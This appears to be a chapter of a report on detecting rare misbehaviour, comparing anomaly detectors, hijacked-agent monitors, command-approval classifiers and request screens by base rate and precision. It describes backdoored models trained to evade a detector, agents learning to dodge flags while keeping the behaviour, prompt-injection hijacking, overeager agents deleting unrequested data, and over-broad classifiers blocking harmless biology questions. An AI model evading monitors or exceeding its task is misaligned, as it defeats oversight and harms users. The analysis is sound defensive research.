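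Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can miss most anomalies at a strict threshold. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves with equal spread, it catches about 75% of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only about 8% at a rate of one in 10,000.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. These are average AUROCs over those detectors.

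| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on nearly all the arithmetic tasks, but with Llama they did badly on most of the others. On some of these, Llama had never learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for city populations and sentiment, but detection still went badly, and the best detector for populations scored only 0.58. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found that success depended largely on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. It concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority.

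One failure came from an accidental imbalance in a set of science questions, where over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Mistral's average score was 0.52. Legitimate answers had changed so much between the trusted data and the test that u no longer described them, an extreme case of the drift problem.

Using several detectors at once offered little protection, because most of those based on activations drew the same distinctions. The performance of two of them had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detectors that measured how parts of the network affected the answer correlated less with the others, at about 0.6, but simply combining the two types did not improve performance.

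"Offline" detectors could also study the unlabelled test prompts. The best of them averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, higher than any detector without this access, but two other offline detectors averaged only 0.78 and 0.83 on Mistral. Bob's prompts were also common in that test, and they all used the same kind of shortcut. A developer looking for one harmful run in 10,000 would not have these advantages.

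### A 2026 method that does not use activations

Keenan and colleagues change the model's weights slightly instead of using its activations. They do this about 1,000 times for a language model, and each time record how well the altered model still predicts the original answer. If two answers rely on the same internal mechanism, each change should make both easier or both harder to predict. The method treats an answer as anomalous if its changes in predictability have little correlation with those of the trusted examples.

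They tested it on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a test because experimenters know which mechanism produced each answer. The AUROCs below are for a version of Google's small Gemma 2 model.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
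| The user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Fixed tag, in a model trained to hide it | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

They argue that this should work because a backdoor that damaged ordinary performance would soon be noticed, so a stealthy one has to depend on changes to the weights that barely affect ordinary answers. This claim about m is more plausible than uniformity. It may not hold for misbehaviour that uses the same mechanisms as honest work, such as when a capable model applies its ordinary planning to a bad goal.

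The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly in quirky arithmetic. That result adds less than it seems to, because arithmetic was already the easy case for activation-based detectors, and the test used only the two original names and questions of the same difficulty as the training data.

In image models, the method also gave unusual scores to harmless pictures from unfamiliar datasets, so it doesn't yet fulfil Christiano's hope of not flagging inputs merely because they are strange. It also takes about 12 seconds per example, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first using a faster detector with a low threshold and then running their method on whatever it flags, which is an automated version of a review band.

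### Agents that adapt and steps that depend on each other

AI behaviour can change in response to a detector, unlike the misspelled surnames that Newcombe's program compared. In the experiment in the third row of the table above, training included a penalty for activations that looked anomalous. The Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 0.94 to 0.66, although the model still responded to its trigger every time. The penalty targeted that detector and not the new method, so the new method's perfect score does not show that it would work against an attack designed to evade it. ARC proposes a harder test, in which the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor.

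This kind of evasion can arise without anyone intending it. If developers train an agent to avoid behaviour that a detector flags, the agent may learn to avoid the flag and keep the behaviour. In the theory's terms, m moves closer to u. If the two become equal for every value of the features, the likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere, and no rule can flag a larger share of harmful runs than of harmless ones.

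A detector is harder to evade when it relies on features that an agent can't change while still causing harm. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered inhumanly fast or continuous activity a weak sign of an AI out of control, because an agent can easily imitate human pacing. They had more confidence in traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most advanced models, since an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of those providers whenever it reasons. An agent that runs entirely on local machines would escape this check.

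The second difference from record linkage is that a run consists of many steps, which are rarely independent. Suppose each of 50 steps is slightly odd, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the ratios gives about 9,100, which looks like strong evidence of misbehaviour. But if all 50 steps are odd because the agent is working in an unfamiliar programming language, the true ratio for the run may be barely above 1.2. The same kind of error arises in record linkage when a father and son share an address, but there only a few fields' ratios are multiplied.

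Dependence also affects false alarm rates. If a detector checks each step separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, an honest run of 200 steps has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm when the steps are independent. When odd steps cluster, fewer runs raise an alarm, but those that do may raise dozens. Known-good runs cluster too, so a threshold based on a thousand runs from one project is less reliable for legitimate work in general than one based on a thousand runs from different projects.

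In principle, the remedy is to calculate each step's ratio given all the steps before it, then multiply the ratios. Statisticians have methods for accumulating evidence this way even when they don't know the distributions in advance. *Sequential anomaly identification with sampling constraints for composite hypotheses* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running score for each source of data, much like a log-likelihood ratio, and estimates the unknown distributions from the observations so far. This should help most with misbehaviour that continues for a long time, since an agent that deletes a database in one step gives the method no earlier misbehaviour to learn from.

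### What remains of the theorem

The exchange argument requires an m and a u that stay fixed while the rule is in use, but it doesn't require independent steps or a base rate. If developers have good examples of a particular kind of misbehaviour and the agent is not adapting to the detector, ranking runs by m/u is still the best they can do with the features they have. For misbehaviour that nobody has seen, they can still control the false alarm rate, at least until legitimate work changes, but they can't calculate the miss rate or show that their ranking is the best.

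Developers can also replace the hidden assumption of a constant m with a deliberate guess. They can list several kinds of possible misbehaviour, estimate m for each, and use a weighted average of the estimates as m. By the same theorem, ranking runs by this average divided by u catches the largest weighted share of the listed kinds for any given false alarm rate. The ranking may do badly on kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the list.

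Expert opinion is one source for such guesses. In 14 interviews by Bollinger and colleagues, experts consistently named two promising signs: an agent that does far more than its task requires, and great sophistication in pursuit of a trivial goal. There was no confirmed case of an AI escaping human control to test these signs against. Doing far more than the task requires may also be common in honest work, which would make the likelihood ratio for that sign modest. Developers can at least use the ordinary runs they already have to measure how often the sign appears in honest work, which is half of the ratio.

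## How well do detectors of AI misbehaviour work when misbehaviour is rare?

When researchers stage misbehaviour to test a detector, they usually make it far more common than a developer would find it in practice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of AI agents' actions. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. Several evaluations summarised performance with an AUROC, which does not depend on that share.

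### Why AUROC ignores the base rate

With S₁ as the score of a random bad case and S₀ as the score of a random good one, Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, defines AUROC as

AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ × P(S₁ = S₀)

so that a tie counts as half a win. The comparison always takes one case from each group, however large the groups are, so the base rate never enters.

In the earlier example with ten scored cases, the legitimate ones scored 5, 12, 20, 38, 47 and 68, and the illegitimate ones 31, 55, 80 and 93. The illegitimate case has the higher score in 20 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If there were 1,000 copies of each legitimate case, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but at a threshold of 50 the rule would flag three illegitimate cases and 1,000 legitimate ones, so its precision would fall from 75% to 0.3%.

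AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of bad cases caught against the false alarm rate, also averages over every possible false alarm rate, including many that nobody would tolerate. A detector that catches no bad cases at false alarm rates below 1%, and all of them at 1% and above, has an AUROC of 0.99. If one run in 1,000 is bad, its precision never exceeds about 9%.

### Detecting hijacked agents

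The October 2026 study that audited the eleven evaluations also included its own tests involving hijacked agents. An agent is hijacked when it follows an instruction that somebody planted in an email or a web page, rather than the user's request. Most of the tests used AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. It has 5,536 attacked runs, 4,000 ordinary ones, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 *hard negatives*, which are legitimate cases that closely resemble illegitimate ones.

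The researchers trained several detectors and set each one's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacked training runs. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck flags a run if any action appears to do so.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Precision if 2% of runs are attacks |
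|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Regression on the words in the run | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 runs | at least 77% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the regression detector would catch only about 15 of 20 hijacks in 1,000 sessions and wrongly flag about 188 honest sessions, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%. The neural network's AUROC is only 0.057 higher, but its precision is three times as high because its false alarm rate is less than a quarter of the regression's.

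Average precision does change with the base rate. It averages precision over all thresholds, weighting each by the extra bad cases that threshold catches. For the first detector, it falls from 0.52 when 10% of sessions are hijacked to 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%.

The detector in the last row of the table had mostly learned to recognise how the data was generated, so its result is weaker evidence of a solution than it looks. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training runs and under 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a second benchmark made of recorded agent runs, the detector's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, and no other detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance there either.

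AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on AgentDojo or AgentDrift, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. It still flagged 17.3% of the legitimate runs, giving a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, it flagged only 3.8% of them, and precision rose to 32%. On AgentDrift, though, AlignmentCheck with Sonnet 5.5 flagged 31.3% of the legitimate runs and had a precision of 5.4%. A new user could not easily tell which figure to expect.

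### Precision depends on which legitimate cases are in the test

How well a detector performs depends partly on which legitimate runs it is tested on. The first detector in the table flags 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, so its precision at a 2% attack rate varies threefold depending on the mix of the two.

| Legitimate runs in the test | False alarm rate | Precision | False alerts for each true one |
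|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% | 7.5 |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% | 25 |

The overall false alarm rate is an average over ordinary runs and hard negatives, as with the bank customers who travel abroad. A company where hard negatives made up 5% of legitimate runs would have a false alarm rate of about 13% and a precision of about 11%. Replacing all the ordinary runs with hard negatives would lower precision as much as making attacks more than three times rarer.

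A precision figure therefore means little without both the base rate and a description of the legitimate cases. Developers and critics can skew the figure through their choice of these cases, since a detector will look good if they are easy to tell from misbehaviour and useless if they are all hard.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors that read commands against the hardest possible negatives. In each of its 102 tasks, an innocent-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request, files and command, except that the tool's code is harmless. A detector given only the request and the command must score both versions the same, so its AUROC on these pairs is 0.5 and its precision equals the base rate. Approvers that relied on text blocked dangerous commands and their twins alike. An approver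 that first ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and examined the effects blocked only one of the 102 twins (1.0%).

### Agents that fail without saying so

Bad runs are less rare if the definition includes ordinary failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Many of the agents' failures were silent, meaning that the agent stopped before finishing the task but gave a fluent answer and reported no error. The researchers could check each run against the final state of the customer database.

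The detector adds up three signals with equal weight: how far the agent's activations are from those in successful runs, whether a tool returned an error, and how unusual the text is. Its threshold was set from successful runs alone, using the quantile method. In the test, 144 of the 165 runs had failed.

| False alarm rate | Failures caught | Precision if 87% of runs fail (as tested) | If 5% fail | If 1% fail |
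|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.2% | 98% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 57.6% | 99% | 38% | 10% |

Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank runs for people to review, which seems right. Even the lower precision figures are uncertain, because the test had only 21 successful runs, of which the 10% setting flagged two. The actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anything from about 1% to 30%, which would put precision at a 5% failure rate between 10% and more than 70%.

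A detector's measured performance also depends on which bad cases are in the test. On a larger set of 660 runs, the activation signal alone had an AUROC of 0.79. In a test limited to failures without a tool error, which a developer would most need help finding, its AUROC was 0.62.

The researchers also tested the effect of an outdated reference set of successful runs. They made the airline agent's choices more random, collected 150 new runs, and scored them against the old reference. The AUROC of the activation signal was 0.793, compared with 0.818 for the original agent, and rose to 0.814 when they rebuilt the reference from the new successful runs. These differences are small for a set with 41 successes, so the test is mildly reassuring.

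AUROC is a poor measure of staleness. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a fixed threshold flags many more runs. Something similar happened in the hijacking study. A detector that used embeddings (numerical summaries of text) had a false alarm rate of 0.1% on familiar kinds of work. On medical, coding or web tasks left out of its training, its AUROC was still between 0.90 and 0.96, but its false alarm rate rose to between 4.6% and 10.6%. On banking tasks the scores fell instead, and it caught only 34.5% of attacks.

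### Counting decisions at the actual threshold

Published error rates can also be wrong simply because they were interpolated. DonkeyRail is a public guardrail that flags an AI agent's reply if it is too similar to the documents the agent has retrieved, since copying may pass a planted instruction on to another agent. In a re-analysis of November 2026, Xiao found that the published rates for all 21 versions of DonkeyRail's classifier were interpolated. When no case scored exactly at the chosen threshold, the code estimated the rate from a straight line between the rates at the nearest scores on either side.

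Counting the actual decisions changed the false alarm rate in 19 of the 21 versions, and changed either that rate or the catch rate in all of them. In the most extreme case, the published false alarm rate was 50.0% and the true one was 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. That version was a decision tree with a single split, so it could give only two scores. Any threshold between them flags the high-scoring group, which contained 1.5% of the legitimate replies. Interpolating about halfway between that rate and the 100% rate from flagging everything gives roughly 50%. If one reply in 100 were bad, precision would be 2% at the published rate and 40% at the correct one.

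For the main version, the correction was small, from 2.2% to 1.9%. New test cases made a much bigger difference. Xiao gave the main version 192 legitimate replies, half of them from tasks that asked the agent to quote a text or reuse a template, and it flagged 70. It also missed eight of 19 bad replies. A reply counted as bad if it passed on a planted instruction that two later agents then followed.

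| Legitimate task | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 |
| Paraphrase | 2 of 48 |
| Quotation | 37 of 48 |
| Template reuse | 31 of 48 |

The false alarm rate was 36% mostly because the test included so many copying tasks. In an office where one reply in 20 quotes or reuses a text, the rate would be about 5.5%, based on these figures. Xiao also tried a stricter threshold that flagged none of a separate set of 192 legitimate replies. On the new tasks, which used different wording and document formats, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies and caught only one of the 19 bad ones.

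### Classifiers that approve a coding agent's actions

Coding agents can ask the user before they run a risky command, but users tire of answering. Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer a classifier that approves or blocks commands instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one with two stages. A fast first stage tends to block when unsure, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first flags. Reading files and editing them within the project need no approval.

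Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on two sets of dangerous actions.

| | False alarms on real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real dangerous actions were "overeager" ones, such as deleting something the user had not asked the agent to delete. There were only 52 of them, so the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

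At these rates, the classifier is about 208 times as likely to block a dangerous action as a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.004). If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 17% of blocks are correct. If one in 10,000 is, only 2% are correct, which means 48 false alarms for each dangerous action stopped. That may still be acceptable, because after a false alarm the agent usually just receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

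The case for the second stage is less clear. When one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage removes about 780 false alarms for each extra miss, so it is worth having only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. Deleting a production database is surely worse than 780 retries, though most misses will be milder.

OpenAI's version for its Codex agent reviews only actions that would reach outside a restricted workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and seven were refused. The reviewer therefore refused about 1% of the actions it reviewed, or 0.07% of all actions, and only the first rate is at all comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%. On synthetic test sets, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of actions caused by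 planted instructions, counting only the main kinds of such actions.

OpenAI also compared the reviewer's decisions with users' own on real requests to leave the workspace. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right to approve them, which is doubtful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

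The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is direct evidence of the kind of fatigue Axelsson had expected in people who watch for intrusions, though the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic made the classifier the default for several of its plans in August 2026.

One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported that about 10% of its sessions included a block. If every block were a false alarm, and false alarms occurred independently at the published rate of 0.4%, the average session would have sent about 26 actions to the classifier.

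An independent test gave far worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling a job, that varied how precisely the user had described the task and how much damage a mistake could do. Of the 142 dangerous actions, 115 went ahead (a miss rate of 81%). Of the 111 safe actions, the system blocked 22 (a false alarm rate of 19.8%). The system was therefore slightly less likely to block a dangerous action than a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 0.96).

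This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, since the system allows some kinds of action automatically. But among the 160 that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Many of the scenarios deliberately made it unclear whether the user had authorised the action, so both safe and dangerous actions were hard to classify. A language model also made the initial judgments of which actions were dangerous, with some checking by people. Anthropic's rates may still be right for everyday work, but this result suggests that they are a poor guide to how the classifier handles vague requests with serious consequences.

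Both companies have accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. OpenAI made the same choice for its automatic code reviewer, which looks for bugs in proposed changes, reasoning that people stop using a defence that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

### Classifiers that screen requests to public models

Other classifiers check what users ask a model and what it answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first such system raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a lower refusal rate, 0.05%, in a trial on live traffic. The newer system also has two stages. The first uses little compute and can flag many harmless exchanges, because the second checks what it flags.

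The 0.05% is a flag rate, which is roughly an upper limit on the false alarm rate when bad requests are rare. Precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate, so if one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, at most one flag in 50 is correct.

These companies give their error rates without daily traffic figures, so the table assumes a million cases a day in each row.

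| Classifier | Published rate | False alarms a day, per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% of safe actions | about 4,000 |
| Codex reviewer | 0.07% of all actions | up to 700 |
| Request screening, 2025 | 0.38% of conversations | about 3,800 |
| Request screening, 2026 | 0.05% of traffic | up to 500 |

A service with 100 million exchanges a day would have up to 50,000 false alarms a day even at the lowest of these rates. A conversation can contain many exchanges, so the two screening rates are not strictly comparable.

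The models that Anthropic has released since June 2026 have much broader filters. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models and often passes a blocked request to a less capable model, which makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would be. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the company said that it passed requests on in this way in under 5% of sessions with Fable 5, or fewer than 50,000 in every million. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately started with a very broad biology classifier because developing a more precise one first would have delayed the model.

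Even when the average is under 5%, the rate can be much higher in some subjects. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 in June 2026, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked every question in high-school biology and 73% of those in virology, but none in mathematics or philosophy. The sample is small, and Anthropic may have changed the classifier since. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a similar effect on a standard set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% in independent tests with the safeguards on.

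## How can a rule spare unusual legitimate cases without missing more bad ones?

A higher threshold on Fable 5's biology classifier would have blocked fewer exam questions but let through more dangerous requests. Reducing both errors requires evidence that better distinguishes legitimate cases from illegitimate ones. In Travis County, a second check against state records cleared two-thirds of the flagged voters without any change to a threshold.

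### Choosing what to compare

*Advanced Methods for Record Linkage* notes that Fellegi and Sunter's rule is the best only among rules that use the same *comparison space*, the set of all comparison vectors that the chosen fields can produce. Adding a field creates a new space, which may allow a much better rule.

To choose between two spaces, Fellegi and Sunter set the thresholds so that both have the same error levels μ and λ, then prefer the space that leaves fewer pairs undecided. With P(M) as the share of all pairs that match and P(U) as the rest, the undecided share is

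P(M) × (share of matched pairs undecided) + P(U) × (share of unmatched pairs undecided)

In the earlier example with only surname and postcode, a clerk had to review some pairs. Suppose the files also contain birth dates, which agree in 97% of matched pairs and 0.005% of unmatched ones. If the fields are independent, the best rule now links two records when their birth dates agree or when their surnames and postcodes both agree.

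| | Surname and postcode | Birth date added |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched pairs wrongly linked | 0.5% | 0.006% |
| Matched pairs wrongly rejected | 1% | 0.72% |
| Matched pairs left for the clerk | 4% | none |
| Unmatched pairs left for the clerk | 0.2% | none |

Both errors fall and the review band disappears. (The new rule would also link every pair of twins, a mistake that the independence assumption hides.)

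The share of pairs that are matches can affect which comparison space is best, although it does not affect the best linkage rule. For example, one space might leave 4% of matched pairs and 0.1% of unmatched pairs undecided, while another leaves 1% of matched pairs and 0.2% of unmatched pairs undecided. If one pair in 1,000 is a match, the first space leaves about half as many pairs undecided as the second. If strict blocking has raised the share of matches to a half, the second space leaves less than a third as many undecided as the first. Fellegi and Sunter admit that users may have to guess this share.

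In *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*, Fellegi gives this advice on how many of the shared fields to use: "Generally the more the better". A field that is rarely wrong and rarely agrees by chance will usually raise the weight of matched pairs and lower that of unmatched ones, but a field that mostly repeats another adds little.

### Agents and their behavioural twins

A rule can confuse legitimate cases with bad ones when it doesn't compare the feature that distinguishes them. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) looked for AI agents that employees run on company computers without their IT department's approval. Such an agent keeps a connection open to a remote language model and runs commands on the employee's machine, but many ordinary scripts also keep a connection open and run commands.

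A running program p has a behaviour β(p), such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and an identity ι(p), such as the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs a and b are *behavioural twins* if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector that uses only β must give both programs the same result. If one is an agent and the other isn't, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm, whatever its threshold.

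The researchers built the twins by taking scripts that imitate an agent and pointing them at a service with no AI, such as a public index of software packages. They tested 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, including three twins, five times each on one Windows laptop. Their program, Agent Detector, identifies the remote service from the computer's record of recently looked-up names or from address ranges that AI companies publish. It combines that identification with behaviour and other evidence, such as settings that name a model service. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs.

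| Detector | Agents caught | Harmless programs flagged | Twins among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Behaviour, script interpreters only | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 3 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 3 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0 |

Agent Detector made fewer errors of both kinds than either behavioural rule, but the test conditions favoured it. The researchers had already corrected it after seeing its mistakes on five of the 21 programs, and it still caught two of the agents in only three runs out of five. Only nine of the programs were harmless, so even a perfect score on them is consistent with an actual false alarm rate as high as 34%. The test also scanned each agent seconds after it started, before the record of names had expired. For several providers that record lasts at most five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually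 miss an agent that stays connected. Agent Detector never caught an agent that used an unlisted relay to reach its model.

An extra feature can also do harm. In a mistake that was later corrected, an early version flagged a harmless script because the script had inherited a setting with the address of a model service, although it never contacted one. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the twin argument also has a limit, because real agents may differ from ordinary scripts in finer timing details, and a detector that measured those might separate them by behaviour alone.

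Even a simple feature such as the time of day can help a rule distinguish unusual legitimate activity from attacks. In Canale's simulated company network, detectors at first missed 39 thefts of large volumes of data. A baseline for each account, database table and hour of the day caught 29 of them without adding a false alarm. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 suspicious surges in data copying. Canale wrote the new baseline after seeing which attacks the detectors had missed, so its success on other attacks is uncertain.

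### Exceptions that nobody removes

When a rule keeps flagging the same harmless activity, the easiest fix is usually an exception. In Canale's simulation, one set of rules raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Silencing each rule for the people and machines that had triggered it during a harmless warm-up period cut this to 62, but also lowered the share of attacks caught from 69% to 60%. That is a good tradeoff for most security teams, at least initially.

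*The Exclusion Ratchet* measured what happens to such exceptions over time, using nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. A Sigma rule can exclude harmless activity with a condition such as "alert on this pattern, but not if the program is the backup tool".

A program compared the rule before and after each of 8,234 revisions. It counted a new exclusion if the rule had gained excluding conditions, or more values within them, without gaining conditions that select events. The last requirement leaves out revisions that make a rule cover something new and exclude part of it. Counting values matters because 31% of the new exclusions only added an entry to an existing list, which comparing only the rules' structure would miss.

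Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, a figure that accounts for exclusions too recent to have been followed that long.

To check the count, one researcher labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations, and could not decide 27 of them. Of the 58 revisions that the program had counted as exclusions and the researcher could decide, 48 were real exclusions, a precision of 83% (95% interval 71% to 90%). At that precision, the ratio of exclusions to withdrawals would still be about 4.5 to 1 even if all 304 withdrawals were real.

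The program found an estimated 91% of real exclusions (its recall), but the evidence for this estimate is weak. The largest group of revisions, the 5,861 in which the program saw no change to the exclusions, contributed only 13 decided labels. None of the 13 was a missed exclusion, but if 5% of the whole group were, recall would be about 76%.

Someone who writes an exclusion knows that the excluded pattern is common in legitimate cases (u is high in the likelihood ratio), because false alarms prompted the exclusion, and assumes that it is rare in bad ones (m is low). An attacker who can imitate the pattern raises m. A program without special privileges could imitate about 64% of the excluded file paths by choosing the right file name. Imitating another 33% would require permission to write to a protected folder. The study did not look for attackers who had used these gaps.

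One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used for backups. Ransomware also loads this component just before it encrypts files. In 2022 the rule's maintainer excluded everything in the main program folders and added a comment asking users to replace this exclusion with the exact applications they run. The exclusion was still in the rule three and a half years later.

Exclusions lasted about as long when the rule was the only one covering an attack technique as when it was not, so maintainers do not seem to prioritize the riskiest exclusions. A likely reason is that people review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exclusion prevents the alarms that would prompt someone to reconsider it. Expiry dates would force a review. The study also suggests starting with the 12% of path exclusions that are both broad and easy to imitate, and leaving alone the 18% that are narrow and need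 special privileges.

Some exceptions can be permanent. If a voter has shown an election office a passport, the office can exempt that voter from later citizenship flags without giving other people an exemption they could easily exploit.

### Separate thresholds for unusual groups

A rule can require stronger evidence before flagging cases from an unusual group, which is less drastic than exempting the group. In an invented example, illegitimate cases score 4 on average. Legitimate cases average 1 in the unusual group, which makes up a tenth of all cases, and 0 elsewhere. Scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and illegitimate cases are equally common in both groups. The separate thresholds below correspond to the same likelihood ratio, about 5, in each group.

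| | One threshold, 2.5 | Separate thresholds, 2.4 and 3.03 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate, ordinary group | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| False alarm rate, unusual group | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| False alarm rate, everyone | 1.2% | 0.95% |
| Miss rate, ordinary group | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Miss rate, unusual group | 6.7% | 17% |
| Miss rate, everyone | 6.7% | 6.6% |

Overall, false alarms fall by almost a quarter and misses hardly change. The unusual group has far fewer false alarms, but its offenders are now three times as likely to go undetected as those in the ordinary group.

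Setting a separate threshold for a group takes a lot of data. If the group's false alarm rate is about one in 1,000, observing ten false alarms takes about 10,000 legitimate cases from the group. If the group makes up 1% of all cases, the organisation must collect about a million cases to get that many. Illegitimate cases from the group will be even scarcer, so its m is often a guess. The organisation must also know who belongs to the group before it judges a case, and membership must be hard to fake, because otherwise an attacker will claim it to get the higher threshold.

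The main objection is that two people with the same score can get different treatment. *Through the Fairness Lens* (2023), a study of bias in record matching, describes individual fairness as requiring similar outcomes for similar individuals. At a score of 2.7, the rule above flags a member of the ordinary group and passes a member of the unusual one. This looks like a breach of individual fairness, but the evidence against the two people differs, with a likelihood ratio of about 16 for the first and 1.8 for the second.

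A common threshold isn't neutral either. *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* (2024) shows that a record-matching program's error rates follow different curves for minority and majority groups, so moving a shared threshold changes how fair the program is. *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration* (2024) lists several definitions of fairness, each of which compares a different rate between groups. With the single threshold in the table, offenders in both groups are equally likely to be caught, but innocent members of the unusual group are about ten times as likely to be flagged. Equalising both rates would require better evidence about the unusual group. No pair of useful thresholds can do it, because the scores separate good cases from bad less well in that group.

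The objection is more serious for some groups than for others. A separate threshold for people of one ethnicity would be far harder to defend than one for customers who have told their bank they are travelling, and in many settings it would be illegal. For AI agents, the unfairness falls mainly on their users. If an agent that maintains databases has a higher threshold than one that writes text, the person using the text agent is interrupted more often for similar commands. The higher threshold also lets anyone who hijacks the database agent do more damage before being interrupted.

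### A second look at what the rule flags

A person or a second model can also add evidence by examining the flagged cases. In the earlier example, 100 of a million records were illegitimate, and the rule caught 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Suppose a reviewer then confirms 90% of the flagged illegitimate records and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged legitimate ones.

| | Illegitimate cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
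|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Rule and reviewer, independent errors | 86 | 250 | 25% |
| Rule and reviewer, shared errors | about 86 | 2,500 | 3.3% |
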